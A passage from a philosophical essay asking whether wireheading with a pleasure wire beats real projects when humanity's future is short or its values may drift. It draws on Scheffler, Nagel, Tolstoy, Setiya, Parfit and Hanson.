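5. The wire gives more pleasure than anything else.
6. So I should wirehead.

The second step goes too far. The conjecture says that many activities would lose their appeal, and Scheffler names some that probably wouldn't, including friendship and the relief of severe pain. He also says that the news that humanity is ending wouldn't make it pointless to put a hotel on your Monopoly property, since doing so was already pointless. But he isn't sure that people would still want to play games. They may enjoy games as a rest from things that really matter, and they would no longer need that rest. Or they might still play, accepting a game's pretend importance because so little would really matter, much as the people in James's novel dote on dolls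 because there are no babies.

The third step is more plausible for the wire than for ordinary pleasures. If a person suffers from the lassitude and headaches that James describes, using a droud relieves pain, and that relief is worth having whether humanity has a month left or a million years. This is a good reason for some wireheading, but only with enough current to lift the misery. Once the mother felt well enough to see her friends, pain relief would no longer be a reason to turn the current up further.

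Another of Scheffler's thought experiments helps show what the wire could and couldn't repair. Suppose an all-powerful being offers to make things matter to us again. It could give humanity a future, or it could give us a drug that makes us falsely believe humanity has one. Scheffler expects us not to see these as equally good. Before taking the drug, we would think it was about to make us value our activities by mistake.

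Scheffler's complaint is that the drug would create false beliefs, like the cheerful letters that misled the mother about her children. The droud produces pleasure without false beliefs, so this complaint doesn't apply to it. But the droud wouldn't restore the purposes that the drug imitates, and someone who has lost them may want them more than pleasure.

The being in Scheffler's story can also give humanity a future, which is better than the drug. People in the infertile world would not have that option. Many of them might take the drug if the alternative were despair, while agreeing that it would fix nothing outside their own minds.

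Whether that is enough depends on what they minded about extinction. Johnston reports that Wolf and Frankfurt saw in the lectures a self-regarding reason for each of us to want humanity to survive, since its end would destroy our own ability to value things. A droud that made someone feel better would deal with most of the problem if they minded only their own loss of spirit, but it wouldn't help at all if they minded that there will be no more people.

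Scheffler infers from our dismay that we care about more than our own experiences. Cholbi agrees, but says we may still care only about experiences, our own and other people's. Perhaps we are horrified by what the last generation will feel as its projects fail and its members die.

This is a fair objection to the idea that dismay at extinction refutes the view that only experience has value. But someone who is horrified by other people's suffering already has a reason to stop wireheading and help them.

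### What keeps its value to the last day

The mother's best reason to refuse the wire in the infertile world is that people would still need care. Nursing an elderly neighbour does good immediately, so it has neither weakness of cancer research. If the work gives her only 1 unit of pleasure a year and gives the neighbour 10 units of good, it produces 11 units a year, compared with 10 from the droud, however little time is left. The need for such care would also grow in the last generation, because there would be fewer young people to provide it.

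Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, argues that many people could replace what they lost with projects of this kind. He points out that most jobs already help people who are alive now. A crisis would create new work for therapists and careers advisers. People would no longer have to save resources for later generations and could use them for their own comfort. Most importantly, they could fight poverty, where a single person may be able to save hundreds of lives. A cancer researcher who left her job to do this might have a life at least as valuable as the one she had expected.

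The part about comfort is weak if James is right that comforts would lose their appeal. The part about poverty is stronger, but it leaves open how extinction could fail to make the researcher's life worse if she could have fought poverty all along. Timmerman answers with the example of a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before their first visit. They find other things to do in France and have a better holiday than they would have had in the museum. They could have planned that holiday from the start, but they wouldn't have, so the fire was good for them on balance.

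They were still right to be upset about the Louvre, and Timmerman thinks people would be right to lament the end of humanity even if their own lives went just as well. The world would contain much less good than they had reason to expect. Those who had arranged their lives around having children would have made their sacrifices for nothing. But sadness about the end doesn't mean nothing is worth doing before it.

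His argument assumes that society holds together, most people have many years to live, and there are as many people to help as today. He admits that the number of such projects would shrink with the population. An essay in The Point asks what the last generation could care about passionately, and compares it with the passengers on Flight 93, who could at least tell themselves that other people's lives still mattered. The essay observes that nobody would take up the violin or start a cathedral a few hours before their death. But for most of its life the last generation would have millions or billions of members. Only the final few survivors would have hardly anybody to help except each other.

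Friendship may well keep its value until the end. Scheffler thinks it might even become more important as a source of comfort, though he adds that friends usually need interests outside the friendship. Two people who have stopped caring about music, politics and their work may run out of things to talk about. Even so, a last afternoon with an old friend doesn't need a future to be worthwhile. If the friend would rather not spend it alone, wireheading would deprive them both of that time together.

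Timmerman also argues that art can keep its value. In one example, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for an exhibition that lasts one night. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and she never expected it to influence anyone who wasn't there. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much as they would have otherwise. She may feel that it has lost some value because the tradition of sculpture is ending, but Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken. The example is convincing for work meant only for people now alive.

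Susan Wolf reached a similar conclusion in her commentary. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepted that the news would be disorienting but saw no good reason people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things, become wiser and help each other. Wolf was writing about how people should respond, so she and Scheffler could both be right if most people didn't respond that way.

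If, as she suggests, the flatness is a shock that will pass, the months just after the news are a bad time to choose a lifelong droud. Someone who used one then might never find out whether they would have come to enjoy music again.

Some projects become more important because the end is near. Johansson (2015) argues in *The Importance of a Good Ending* that Scheffler underestimated how much a good ending matters. If part of the horror of the asteroid is that it would end human history badly, people have a reason to make the ending better. They could settle old quarrels, or make sure that nobody dies alone. In the infertile world they could also do some good that outlasts them. Altshuler notes that saving the African rhino from destruction by humans would be useless if an asteroid was about to hit. If only humans were dying out, the project could become more urgent, because it would then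 have a clear end in sight.

All these reasons apply only if the droud would take time away from something else. If everyone in the last generation had a droud, and Scheffler's robots fed and washed them, no neighbour would need nursing and nobody would be lonely. Cholbi thinks we could coherently believe that extinction is bad only because of what the last generation would feel. On that view, giving everyone a droud looks like an excellent solution. As with Nozick's machines for the whole family, the mother would have a reason to refuse only if she wanted more than good experiences for the people she loves.

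Before accepting, she would have to be sure that the end was coming. In James's novel, nearly everyone has accepted that the infertility is permanent, and then a woman becomes pregnant. A small group risks a great deal to protect her and the baby. If they had all been wireheading, she would have had only the robots to help her.

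## Whether something must last to be worth doing

The people in James's novel expect humanity to end within a lifetime. We can hope humanity lasts much longer, but the universe will still become uninhabitable eventually. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977), nine-year-old Alvy Singer reads that the universe is expanding, concludes that it will one day break apart, and stops doing his homework. "What's the point?" he asks. His mother takes him to a doctor, who tells him that nothing will happen for billions of years and that we have to try to enjoy ourselves while we're here.

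Audiences laugh at Alvy, but few would laugh at someone who despaired because the world was ending next month. Scheffler asked why the date should make such a difference. He observed that people stay calm if they expect humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their own deaths, even if it won't last forever. He wasn't sure they have a reason for this. He guessed that we judge what matters on the scale of daily life and don't know how to think about billions of years, so an end that distant confuses us more than it upsets us.

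That may explain why most people are calm, but it won't reassure Alvy. If we stay calm only because we can't grasp the figure, a boy who can grasp it might be right to worry.

In Boston Review, Johnston tried to show that Alvy must be wrong. Suppose a life can be worthwhile only if other worthwhile lives come after it. Nobody comes after the last generation, so their lives aren't worthwhile. But then no worthwhile lives come after the generation before them, so those lives aren't worthwhile either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Unless humanity lasts for ever, the condition implies that nobody has ever had a worthwhile life. Johnston calls it a "Ponzi condition", after the fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

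Johnston thinks the joy people take in music, meals and each other's company shows that something need not last to be worth doing. In his view, Alvy's real problem is that he is joyless, and the doctor gave him good advice.

Johnston's argument works against the strict condition, but not against a milder one. Suppose half of what makes a life worthwhile has nothing to do with the future, and the other half depends on how worthwhile the next generation's lives are. The last generation's lives are then worth half of what they would be if humanity went on for ever. Lives in the generation before are worth three quarters (half, plus half of a half), and lives in the one before that are worth seven eighths. Ten generations before the end, the loss is about one part in 2,000.

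This would give us a reason for the attitude that puzzled Scheffler. Dismay would be justified for the people in the infertile world but not for Alvy. The proportions are invented, but the pattern holds whenever at least some of a life's worth doesn't depend on the lives that come after it.

### The permanence argument

Some people conclude from worries like Alvy's that we should live for pleasure. The defender of wireheading in the forum exchange came close to this with "nothing fragile survives". Set out in steps, the argument is:

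1. Whatever leaves no lasting trace has no worth.
2. Nothing we do leaves a lasting trace.
3. So none of our projects has any worth, and we should take what pleasure we can.

The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy accepted both premises for a time. In *A Confession* (1882), he describes how accepting them brought him close to suicide when he was healthy, famous, happily married and not yet fifty. While managing his estate, he would suddenly wonder what would come after he had some 16,000 acres and 300 horses, or what it would matter if he became more famous than Shakespeare. He and everyone he loved would die, people would forget his work, and he could find no meaning in his life that death wouldn't destroy.

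But Tolstoy didn't conclude that he should live for pleasure. He retells an Eastern fable about a traveller who climbs into a dry well to escape a wild beast and sees a dragon at the bottom. The traveller clings to a twig while two mice gnaw through it, and licks a few drops of honey from its leaves. The dragon is death, and the honey is Tolstoy's love of his family and of writing, which he no longer enjoyed. He knew people who were aware that they would die and still enjoyed life, but he thought they could only because their imaginations were dull. He also quotes Ecclesiastes, whose speaker tried wine, gardens and music and decided that they were vanity too.

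Tolstoy's reasoning was more consistent than the argument for pleasure. The pleasure of the wire leaves no lasting trace either, so if the first premise is true, an evening with a droud is as worthless as one spent draining a marsh. A droud might have restored the pleasure Tolstoy had lost, but by his own standard that pleasure would have been worthless.

A defender of wireheading could say that pleasure is worth having even if it leaves no trace. But the defender would then have to explain why this is true only of pleasure, since a mother could say the same of her daughter's recovery from a fever. If the defender instead says that nothing has any worth, we have no more reason to wirehead than to do anything else.

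Tolstoy eventually decided that he could not have found a lasting meaning because he had looked for it only among things that end. He turned to religious faith, which promised union with an eternal God. He still believed that a meaningful life requires something permanent, but no longer that everything ends. This answer won't help people who don't share his faith, but they may not need it. Scheffler points out that many people who expect no life after death still commit themselves to projects and relationships. That doesn't prove them right, but it shows that people can value things without expecting them to last.

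### A million years from now

In *The Absurd* (1971), Nagel rejects the first premise. People often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that if this is true, nothing about the world in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then.

Nagel's reply can look like a debating trick, and someone who cares about the distant future may not accept that nothing in a million years matters now. But if events can matter across a million years, it's hard to see why the daughter's happiness today should stop mattering just because everyone has forgotten it. Nagel adds that we can't know her happiness won't matter in a million years unless we already know it doesn't matter at all, which the argument was supposed to prove.

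If "matter" only means "have effects", the two directions differ, because the present can affect the future but not the reverse. The mother's actions may well have no noticeable effects in a million years, but we would still need a reason to think they must have such effects to be worthwhile. Nagel asks how it would help if they did. If her daughter's happiness isn't worth anything in itself, it's unclear why making somebody else happy a million years later would be worth more. Extending our own lives wouldn't help either, in his view, since a life that is absurd for seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it went on for ever.

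Not everything we do needs a later purpose. Nagel says nobody needs a further justification to take an aspirin for a headache, visit an exhibition by a painter they admire, or stop a child from touching a hot stove. Such chains of justification end within life, and they would have to end somewhere even if life were endless.

Taking an aspirin for your own pain and pulling a child's hand away from a hot stove to protect the child are both worth doing, whether or not anything lasts. Nagel's reply therefore defends wireheading against the argument that only lasting things are worth doing, but it defends a mother's care for her children equally well. It is a weaker defense of cancer research when an asteroid is going to hit Earth.

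Nagel does think life is absurd, but for a reason unrelated to how long it lasts. We take our lives seriously, yet we can always step back and see that everything we take seriously is open to doubt. A mouse can't do this, so its life isn't absurd. Nagel allows that a person who drifted from impulse to impulse might also have a less absurd life, though not a meaningful one. A droud might be an efficient way to get such a life. But Nagel doesn't think we need to escape absurdity, since it comes from one of our most interesting abilities, and he recommends meeting it with irony.

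### Whether only pleasure is complete in itself

A better argument for the wire doesn't assume that something must be permanent to be worth doing. Pleasure has whatever worth it has while we are feeling it, and nothing that happens afterwards can take that away, whereas a project gets its worth from its outcome. If the world ends when the mother has drained only half the marsh, her work has achieved nothing, but half an evening with the droud would still have given her half an evening's pleasure. So if she can't count on finishing what she starts, she should choose pleasure.

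This is a good reason not to start on the marsh when the end is near. But it doesn't apply to a project that she can finish and that will be useful for a century, because that project achieves its outcome even though the outcome won't last forever. It also doesn't apply to much of what people do, which isn't a project.

Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, separates "telic" activities, which aim at a point where they will be finished, from "atelic" activities, which don't. Walking home is telic, because it is over when you get there. Going for a walk is atelic, because you can stop but never complete it, and you are already doing it as soon as you start walking. Setiya thinks Aristotle may have had the same distinction in mind in a difficult passage of the *Metaphysics*. Aristotle says there that someone who is learning a thing has not yet learned it, but someone who is seeing has already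 seen, and someone who is living well has already lived well.

Setiya wanted to explain why successful people sometimes feel that their lives are empty. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had been brought up to reform the world, asked himself at 20 whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realised that he wouldn't. On Setiya's account, someone who lives mainly for projects loses a source of purpose each time they finish one. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. Living for ever would only give such a person more projects to finish. His remedy is to care more about atelic activities, such as spending time with friends.

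An afternoon with a friend, like pleasure, is complete at each moment. If the world ended at four o'clock, the two friends would still have spent the time until four together. Similarly, children chasing each other round a garden don't need to finish the game to have been playing it.

The mother wants her friend's company, and she gets it, because her friend is there and glad to be with her. The wire might give her the same pleasure when she is alone. Both the visit and the pleasure can be worth having without any later outcome, so that can't be a reason to prefer the wire. The mother has to compare what the two afternoons contain, and a shorter future leaves less time for either.

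Setiya admits that people can't spend time together without doing something. He imagines friends building a matchstick model of a baseball stadium. Their aim might be to finish the model, or they might be building it as a way to spend time together. In the second case, they lose little if the world ends when the model is half built.

### Whether enjoying the moment is enough

In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen doubts that activities with no further aim can make a life meaningful. He imagines a slacker who gives up his projects to go for walks, smoke cannabis and hang out with his friends until he dies. The slacker wasn't trying to achieve anything, but he still achieved nothing. Kauppinen also argues that we can't save a futile project by concentrating on the process. An accountant who uses sophisticated mathematics to swindle pensioners can't make the swindle worthwhile by thinking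 only about the mathematics. A philosopher who enjoys working on a problem has to take it seriously, which is hard to do while thinking that it makes no difference whether anyone solves it.

If Kauppinen is right, the mother can't rescue a doomed marsh by learning to love digging. That seems true if she only ever dug for the sake of the farm. But chess players try hard to win although winning may matter to them only within the game, and there is nothing incoherent about that. A goal with no importance outside an activity spoils it only for people who took it up because they thought the goal was important. (The accountant's goal is worse than unimportant, since it harms people.)

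Kauppinen thinks some worthwhile activities have no finishing point. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes Setiya listing parenting among them, and Kauppinen agrees that you can't finish being a parent. But he points out that parents have an aim beyond the activity itself, their child's welfare, and that they can succeed or fail at it. He says the same of friendship and of running a dog shelter. Unlike digging a canal, running a shelter is never finished, because the dogs need care every day.

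He adds that a single act, such as feeding one dog, gets much of its significance from a lasting commitment. This makes time relevant again, since an hour with a stranger isn't a friendship. But a friendship takes years and doesn't have to last forever, and two old friends meeting for the last time have already had those years.

By Kauppinen's standard, wireheading is even worse than the slacker's life. The slacker has friends, whom he can treat well or badly, but nobody can be good at receiving an electric current. A hedonist could reply that this is a standard for a meaningful life, not a pleasant one. That is fair, but the reply relies on the claim that only pleasure matters, rather than the claim that only pleasure keeps its value when the future is short.

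### A hundred years, ten thousand and ten million

The objector in the forum exchange seemed to hold an intermediate view, that good things are better if they last longer but still count if they last a finite time. Johnston's view is similar. He suggests that if even a few people come close to the purest kind of joy, that may be enough to make the whole human enterprise worthwhile, and the rest of our future would be "a well-earned bonus".

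People who hold this view could mean that a longer future contains more good in total, or that it makes our own lives more worthwhile. These claims have different implications for the periods that the objector mentioned. If a new generation is born every 25 years, there will be 4 more generations in the next 100 years, 400 in the next 10,000, and 400,000 in the next 10 million. If each generation contains the same amount of good, 10 million years contain 1,000 times as much as 10,000 years, which is a very large difference to anyone who could affect which of the two we get.

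The effect on our own lives may be much smaller. The table uses the milder condition from the discussion of Alvy, that part of a life's worth depends on how worthwhile the next generation's lives are. It shows what our lives would be worth, compared with what they would be worth if humanity lasted forever.

| Humanity ends | Half depends on the next generation | Nine tenths depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
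| With this generation | 50% | 10% |
| In 100 years | 97% | 41% |
| In 10,000 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| In 10 million years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Someone whose sense of purpose depends heavily on posterity could reasonably be upset to learn that humanity had only 100 years left. But learning that it had 10,000 years instead of 10 million would make almost no difference to how worthwhile their own life was, even though nearly all the good they had expected in the future would be lost.

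The choice between the wire and a real project may not change either. In the marsh calculation, any date after year 170 favoured the marsh, so 10,000 years and 10 million give the same answer. The longest period matters more for projects whose benefits arrive very slowly or that affect how long people survive. If she would rather spend the afternoon with her friend than with the droud, none of these dates gives her a reason to change her mind.

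The philosopher James Lenman, whose view Scheffler reports, would dispute that the total matters. He argues that since humanity will die out someday, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether this happens sooner or later, although each generation has its own reasons to prefer later. Someone who thinks that more worthwhile lives make the world better will disagree. But even on Lenman's view, the mother has good reason to want her children's generation to have successors, and nothing in it suggests that she should care less about her children because their line will someday end.

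## If one's values will be replaced by others

The mother's family line might continue for millions of years and still abandon everything she cared about. Suppose she drains the marsh because she wants her family to eat well and stay together in the village. The family could die out, as in the infertile world. It could also flourish, while the people who own the farm a few centuries from now care about things that would baffle her. Or she might lose interest at sixty, sell the land and go travelling.

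Extinction leaves nobody to judge the result. If the mother's descendants replace her values with others, they will probably be content with the exchange, and if her own values change, she will be content with it herself. Only the mother as she is today objects. Such changes are called value drift, whether they happen in one person or in a whole society. The objector's concession about "some wire-heading" concerned a world where everything disappears, and it doesn't obviously extend to one still full of minds.

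### How competition could change what minds want

The future that the forum commenters named after Robin Hanson resembles one he sketched in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Hanson calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Economic growth must therefore slow almost to a stop, but population growth need not slow with it. People in rich countries have few children today, while some small groups, such as the Hutterites, have many. Hanson expects groups like these to outgrow the economy until most people live near subsistence, unless a strong central authority prevents it.

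This process can change what people value without anyone changing their mind. If 1% of a population doubles every 25 years, the rest stays the same size, and all children keep their parents' values, the 1% becomes the majority in less than 170 years. In practice, many children leave the groups they grew up in, which slows the change but also gives an advantage to the groups that are best at keeping their children.

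Hanson expects our descendants to redesign their minds and bodies as they spread through space, which would give competition far more variety to select from. They would look back on our time as a "dreamtime", when people were rich enough to act on false beliefs and on values that didn't help them survive or multiply. He thinks these descendants will be "basically happy", and he imagines them telling tragic stories about people of our era who saw the change coming, found it horrifying and failed to stop it. A commenter objected that whoever is in charge may restrict births once they cause trouble. Hanson later admitted, in *Dreamtime Drift*, that he hadn't thought much about how painful the return to harsher competition might be.

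The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a darker view of the same kind of selection in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He pointed out that we may enjoy music, jokes and friendship only because such tastes were useful to our ancestors. In a future economy, the most successful minds might do nothing except dull, intensive work. He also imagined minds that run on computers and hand over one mental task after another to specialised software, because the software does it better, until nothing conscious remains, even though the civilisation could be technically magnificent.

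Bostrom presented these as possibilities. He thought that under some conditions only a worldwide authority could prevent them, by changing what competition rewards. Hanson has said it is acceptable, "if not ideal", for our descendants' values to differ from ours, and that trying to set up a world government soon to stop this looks more dangerous.

The change could take decades rather than aeons. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson assumes that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy, and that this speed will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present speed, cultural change that would now take a thousand years would take twenty, the time the mother needs to drain her marsh.

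We can know how fast values change without knowing which ones will change. A reader of *Value Deathism* (2010), an essay by Vladimir Nesov, distinguished the values of educated modern Westerners from those common to every civilisation so far, such as disapproval of stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Parents wanted their children to thrive before farming began, and still wanted it after industrialisation. This is some evidence that the wish would survive another change of that kind, but not that it would survive if people started redesigning minds.

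### A disaster, or a good thing that ends

The objector didn't think a few centuries of human plenty followed by aeons of alien minds would be hell, but Nesov would call it a catastrophe. He argues that if future agents have different values, the whole future will be far worse by our values than it could have been, and that a gradual change is no better than a sudden one if it ends in the same place. He compares people who tell themselves this is fine because they can't see how to prevent it to people who decide that death must be good because they can't avoid it.

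One reader replied that what is possible does affect what we should want. On this view, someone who longs to square the circle and learns that it can't be done should stop trying and even stop wanting to. The advice to stop trying is sound, but the advice to stop wanting suits geometry better than it suits a parent whose child has an incurable illness. Even if she has to stop looking for a cure, she isn't making a mistake by wishing there were one.

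Nesov and the objector may disagree less than they seem to, because the objector is comparing the future with an empty universe and Nesov is comparing it with the best that could have happened. Suppose a century of human plenty is worth 100 units, and three such centuries are followed by a million years of alien minds that are neither good nor bad. This future is worth 300 units, which is much better than an empty universe. But if human plenty could have lasted through the million years too, those years would have been worth a million units, so nearly all of the possible value is lost.

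The result depends heavily on the value of the alien centuries. If each is worth −1, because the minds in it experience slightly more suffering than enjoyment, the alien centuries add up to −10,000, and the future as a whole is worse than nothing. If each is worth 1, they add 10,000, and the three human centuries are a small part of the total.

Whichever figure is right, it gives the mother no reason to choose the droud. If the alien centuries are worth nothing, she just has a shorter period to work for. If they will be bad, she has an extra reason to act, provided she can do something about it. If they will be good, part of what she hoped for will continue without her family.

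Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, suggests that the figure is above zero. He was responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would kill everyone and probably feel no joy afterwards. As Hanson paraphrases them, few possible minds feel joy, and we can predict little about what a mind will eventually want from how it was trained. He objects that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones, and he thinks joy is likely to be common.

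This is a good objection to anyone who thinks every change in a mind destroys its value, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the amount of change matters. A great-granddaughter has a human brain and probably spent her childhood among people who loved her, while a mind designed to run a warehouse might have neither. Hanson thinks human culture makes people nearly as pliable as machines, which would narrow the gap, but he doesn't show that it would close the gap. The prospect of joyful successors also reassures hedonists more than it does the mother, who wants things for her family besides joy.

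Almost any mind will be glad to have the values it has, so it proves little when people defend drift, as they sometimes do, by pointing out that we're glad our ancestors didn't fix our values. If our descendants came to enjoy cruelty, they would be grateful that nobody had prevented it. A more useful test would be whether the ancestors would approve of what came after them if they understood everything. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* includes the reply that earlier humans would not endorse the loss of their values. That is probably too sweeping, since a slave-owner might come to see that slavery was wrong if somebody showed him why. But it is a fair reply to Hanson if, as he suggests, most of the change comes from competition and accident and very little from good arguments.

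### Recognising worth in an alien future

Suppose the mother could see her descendants ten thousand years from now. Every evening they sit together in a hall for three hours, silent and motionless. They might be listening to music that she can't hear, or each of them might be using a droud.

The online note *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* discusses a larger version of this problem. It describes hypothetical videos from two distant futures. In one, alien machines replaced us early on. In the other, humans spent a million years growing into minds as big as galaxies. Both sets of videos would look like nonsense to us, so it's hard to say why we should prefer the human future.

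Some of our projects might recognisably continue in the human future. People would still be trying to understand things, teaching, and making friends and families, though in forms we would find bizarre. A video is also poor evidence for judging such a world. To judge it properly, you would have to go through the decisions that led to it in order, hear the arguments, try some of the experiences, and perhaps become clever enough to follow it all, which might take a million years. The note concludes that a thoughtful human future probably contains a great deal of worth that we can't yet see, and that an alien one probably doesn't. It doesn't claim that you would approve of the human future at the end of this process, and it rejects the idea that any future reached by reasonable-looking steps must be good.

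The mother could apply this to the hall now by asking how the custom began, whether the people who started it knew what they were giving up, and whether anyone gets up when a child cries.

Retracing the decisions works less well if people made them under competitive pressure. Each step towards Bostrom's economy without conscious beings could look sensible to the people taking it, because anyone who refused would go out of business. Someone who retraced these steps would understand why the last conscious mind had disappeared, but would have no more reason to be pleased about it.

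Our values could also coexist with theirs. In discussing whether people should hand over control to AI systems, Forethought mentions a possible deal in which present values would govern nearby space while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. Hanson similarly hopes that displaced minds might retire to some margin and live off their investments, though he warns that nothing guarantees this. Such an arrangement would give the mother almost everything she wants, since she wants only one village, but very little to someone who wants the whole universe to reflect their values.

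### The young Russian

People can replace their own values by changing their minds. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as dead and of the man asking as a corrupted later self.

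In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel that she had made her promise to the young man, that only he could release her from it, and that he was no longer there to do so. It would be as if she had obligations to two different people.

The nobleman has the same motive Gandhi had for refusing the murder pill. But he can't refuse to get older, so he can only limit what the man he becomes will be able to do.

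Whether he is right to do so depends on why the older man changes. He might have grown used to a comfortable life, or he might have discovered that the local moneylender will own all the land within two years of the gift and that the peasants would be better off with long leases. The young man would want to know about the moneylender. The promise was too strict because it required his wife to ignore good reasons as well as bad ones. He could have asked her to consent only if she was convinced that the gift would not help the peasants.

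Readers of *Value Deathism* disagreed about value drift partly because they had different examples in mind, such as dinners and moneylending. One wrote that his ancestors had disapproved of lending at interest and would have changed their minds if they had seen what loans can do. Another wanted his values to respond to what he learned, and wanted future decisions made by people who had seen what the future was like. A commenter on *What's your P(weird)?* thought that a change in terminal values, the things someone wants for their own sake, was almost certainly bad unless the person valued that process of change. Many people do seem to value something like it, since they read novels and befriend people unlike themselves knowing that this may change what they care about. Few of them would accept the same change as readily if a blow to the head caused it.

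### What expected drift does to long plans

A person who expects their values to change might reason as follows. A twenty-year plan requires me to keep wanting it for twenty years, and I probably won't. I'll then abandon the work, or finish it and not care. Pleasure this evening only requires that I want it this evening, so I should choose it.

If there is a 5% chance each year that the mother will lose interest in the marsh and stop digging, the chance that she will keep going for twenty years is only about 36%. If a half-drained marsh is useless, she will probably have wasted her time.

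She could also divide the marsh into four fields and finish one every five years, rather than use the droud or commit to the twenty-year plan. She would then have a 77% chance of finishing the first field, and would drain about 2.2 fields on average. With the twenty-year plan, the average is only 1.4, because she has a 36% chance of draining all four and otherwise drains none.

She could also bind herself, like the nobleman, by paying a contractor in advance. This costs money, and it goes on costing money if she learns that the marsh protects the village from floods. Or she could share the task. If she and two cousins each have a 36% chance of still caring after twenty years, and any one of them could see the work through, the chance that at least one still cares is about 74%. (This assumes that they change independently. Cousins who live in the same village and hear the same gossip may well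 lose interest together, so it would help to recruit somebody from elsewhere.)

Some of the risk may not be worth avoiding. If half of the mother's possible changes of mind would come from learning something important about marshes, she should want to remain open to that half.

Her loss of interest also threatens only the part of the plan that still needs her. Once the farm is working, it can feed her grandchildren even if she finds it tedious. Her drift therefore differs from the yearly risk of disaster in the marsh calculation, where a flood or plague would end the benefits as well. Drift among her descendants is more dangerous to her plan, because they could flood the fields again to attract geese.

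### Giving up in case one gives up

None of these remedies is perfect, and a mother who cares about pleasure as well as her family might still choose the droud. Drift makes the marsh less likely to succeed, and that can lead her to choose the droud, just as a higher risk of flooding could.

For somebody who cares only about the world, however, choosing the droud because one's values may drift is self-defeating. Buying a lifelong droud today would raise the mother's chance of giving up the marsh before she finishes it from 64% to 100%. If the young Russian had reasoned this way, he would have feared that his corrupted later self would keep the land and spend the rents on champagne, and so he would have torn up the document and done the same thing several years early.

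Even if the droud left her as fond of her family as before and only kept her in the armchair, the marsh would not be drained. If she feared that nobody would act on her values in twenty years, using the droud means that nobody acts on them now.

There is an odd exception for a future self who would do harm. If the nobleman expected to become a brutal landlord, he might serve his present ideals by arranging for his later self to spend his days on a droud, where he couldn't flog anyone. The bliss would only be a kindness to the man he had imprisoned. The exception doesn't cover the mother, who expects her future self to do nothing worse than travel.

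The mother might instead doubt whether her values deserve such loyalty. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of *Minds Almost Meeting*, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson suggests that much of what is in our minds got there hastily and without careful thought, so we should wonder about all of it. This gives her a good reason to examine her attachment to the village, but no reason to trust her liking for pleasure more, because that also got there without careful thought.

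### Whether a value counts when nobody holds it

Suppose the nobleman's wife keeps her promise. The peasants get the land, and the middle-aged man, who no longer wants them to have it, is furious. The young man has got what he wanted, but it's unclear whether this benefits anyone except the peasants.

Some past wishes plainly stop giving a person reason to act. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who resolves to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. At fifty, he no longer wants to. Few people would say he should ride one anyway because he wanted to as a boy.

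Parfit explained part of this by distinguishing wishes that are conditional on our still having them from wishes that aren't. If I want to swim this evening, I normally mean only if I still feel like it then. The boy's wish was probably like this. But a young man might want to be a poet when he is older, even if he no longer wants to be one by then. If he has lost all interest in poetry by fifty, it still seems strange to say that he has a reason to start writing poems, so even an unconditional wish doesn't automatically give a reason to someone who no longer has it.

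The nobleman's wish was also unconditional, as he intended and the document shows. Unlike the poet's wish, it would benefit other people. If the wife thinks the peasants should have the land, she can keep the promise for their sake, without considering what her husband's younger self is owed.

Death raises the same problem, but without later wishes that conflict with earlier ones. A reader of *Value Deathism* pointed out that nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life on condition that someone tortures their family a minute after their death. This is convincing evidence that people care about what happens after they die. They would refuse the money because the torture would be terrible for their family, whether or not it would also be bad for the dead person.

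Philosophers who think that the dead person suffers a harm too have to say when the harm occurs. George Pitcher, in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), answered that the person is harmed while still alive. If the world blew up during the next presidency after Ronald Reagan's, he wrote, it would be true even during Reagan's term that Reagan was the second-to-last president. The explosion would not have to cause anything in the past. In the same way, if the mother's children will starve after her death, it is already true while she tucks them into bed that her greatest wish will fail.

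Others, such as the philosopher Chris Heathwood, hold that getting what you want is good for you only if you want it when you get it. On this view, the gift of the land does the nobleman no good, and a farm that feeds the mother's grandchildren after her death adds nothing to how well her life went. The view deals with the roller coaster case. It also avoids a problem that Parfit raised. Suppose I meet a stranger on a train, hear that she is seriously ill and hope she recovers. We never meet again, and she recovers years later, when I have forgotten her. It's hard to believe that my life went better at that moment.

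Parfit considered another way to exclude the stranger: counting only wishes about one's own life. Some events after death would still count. If the lives of the mother's children go badly because of mistakes she made in raising them, she has failed at something that took up much of her life, whether or not she lived to see it.

This dispute bears on the choice between the marsh and the droud mainly for someone who wants to know which would give her the better life. If Heathwood is right, benefits that arrive after she has died or changed her mind can't make up for the pleasure she gave up, whereas if Pitcher is right, at least some of them can. But the mother was draining the marsh so that her grandchildren could eat, not to improve her own life, and they will need food whether or not anyone still shares her reasons for growing it.

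## Whether pleasure and real pursuits hold up over a very long life

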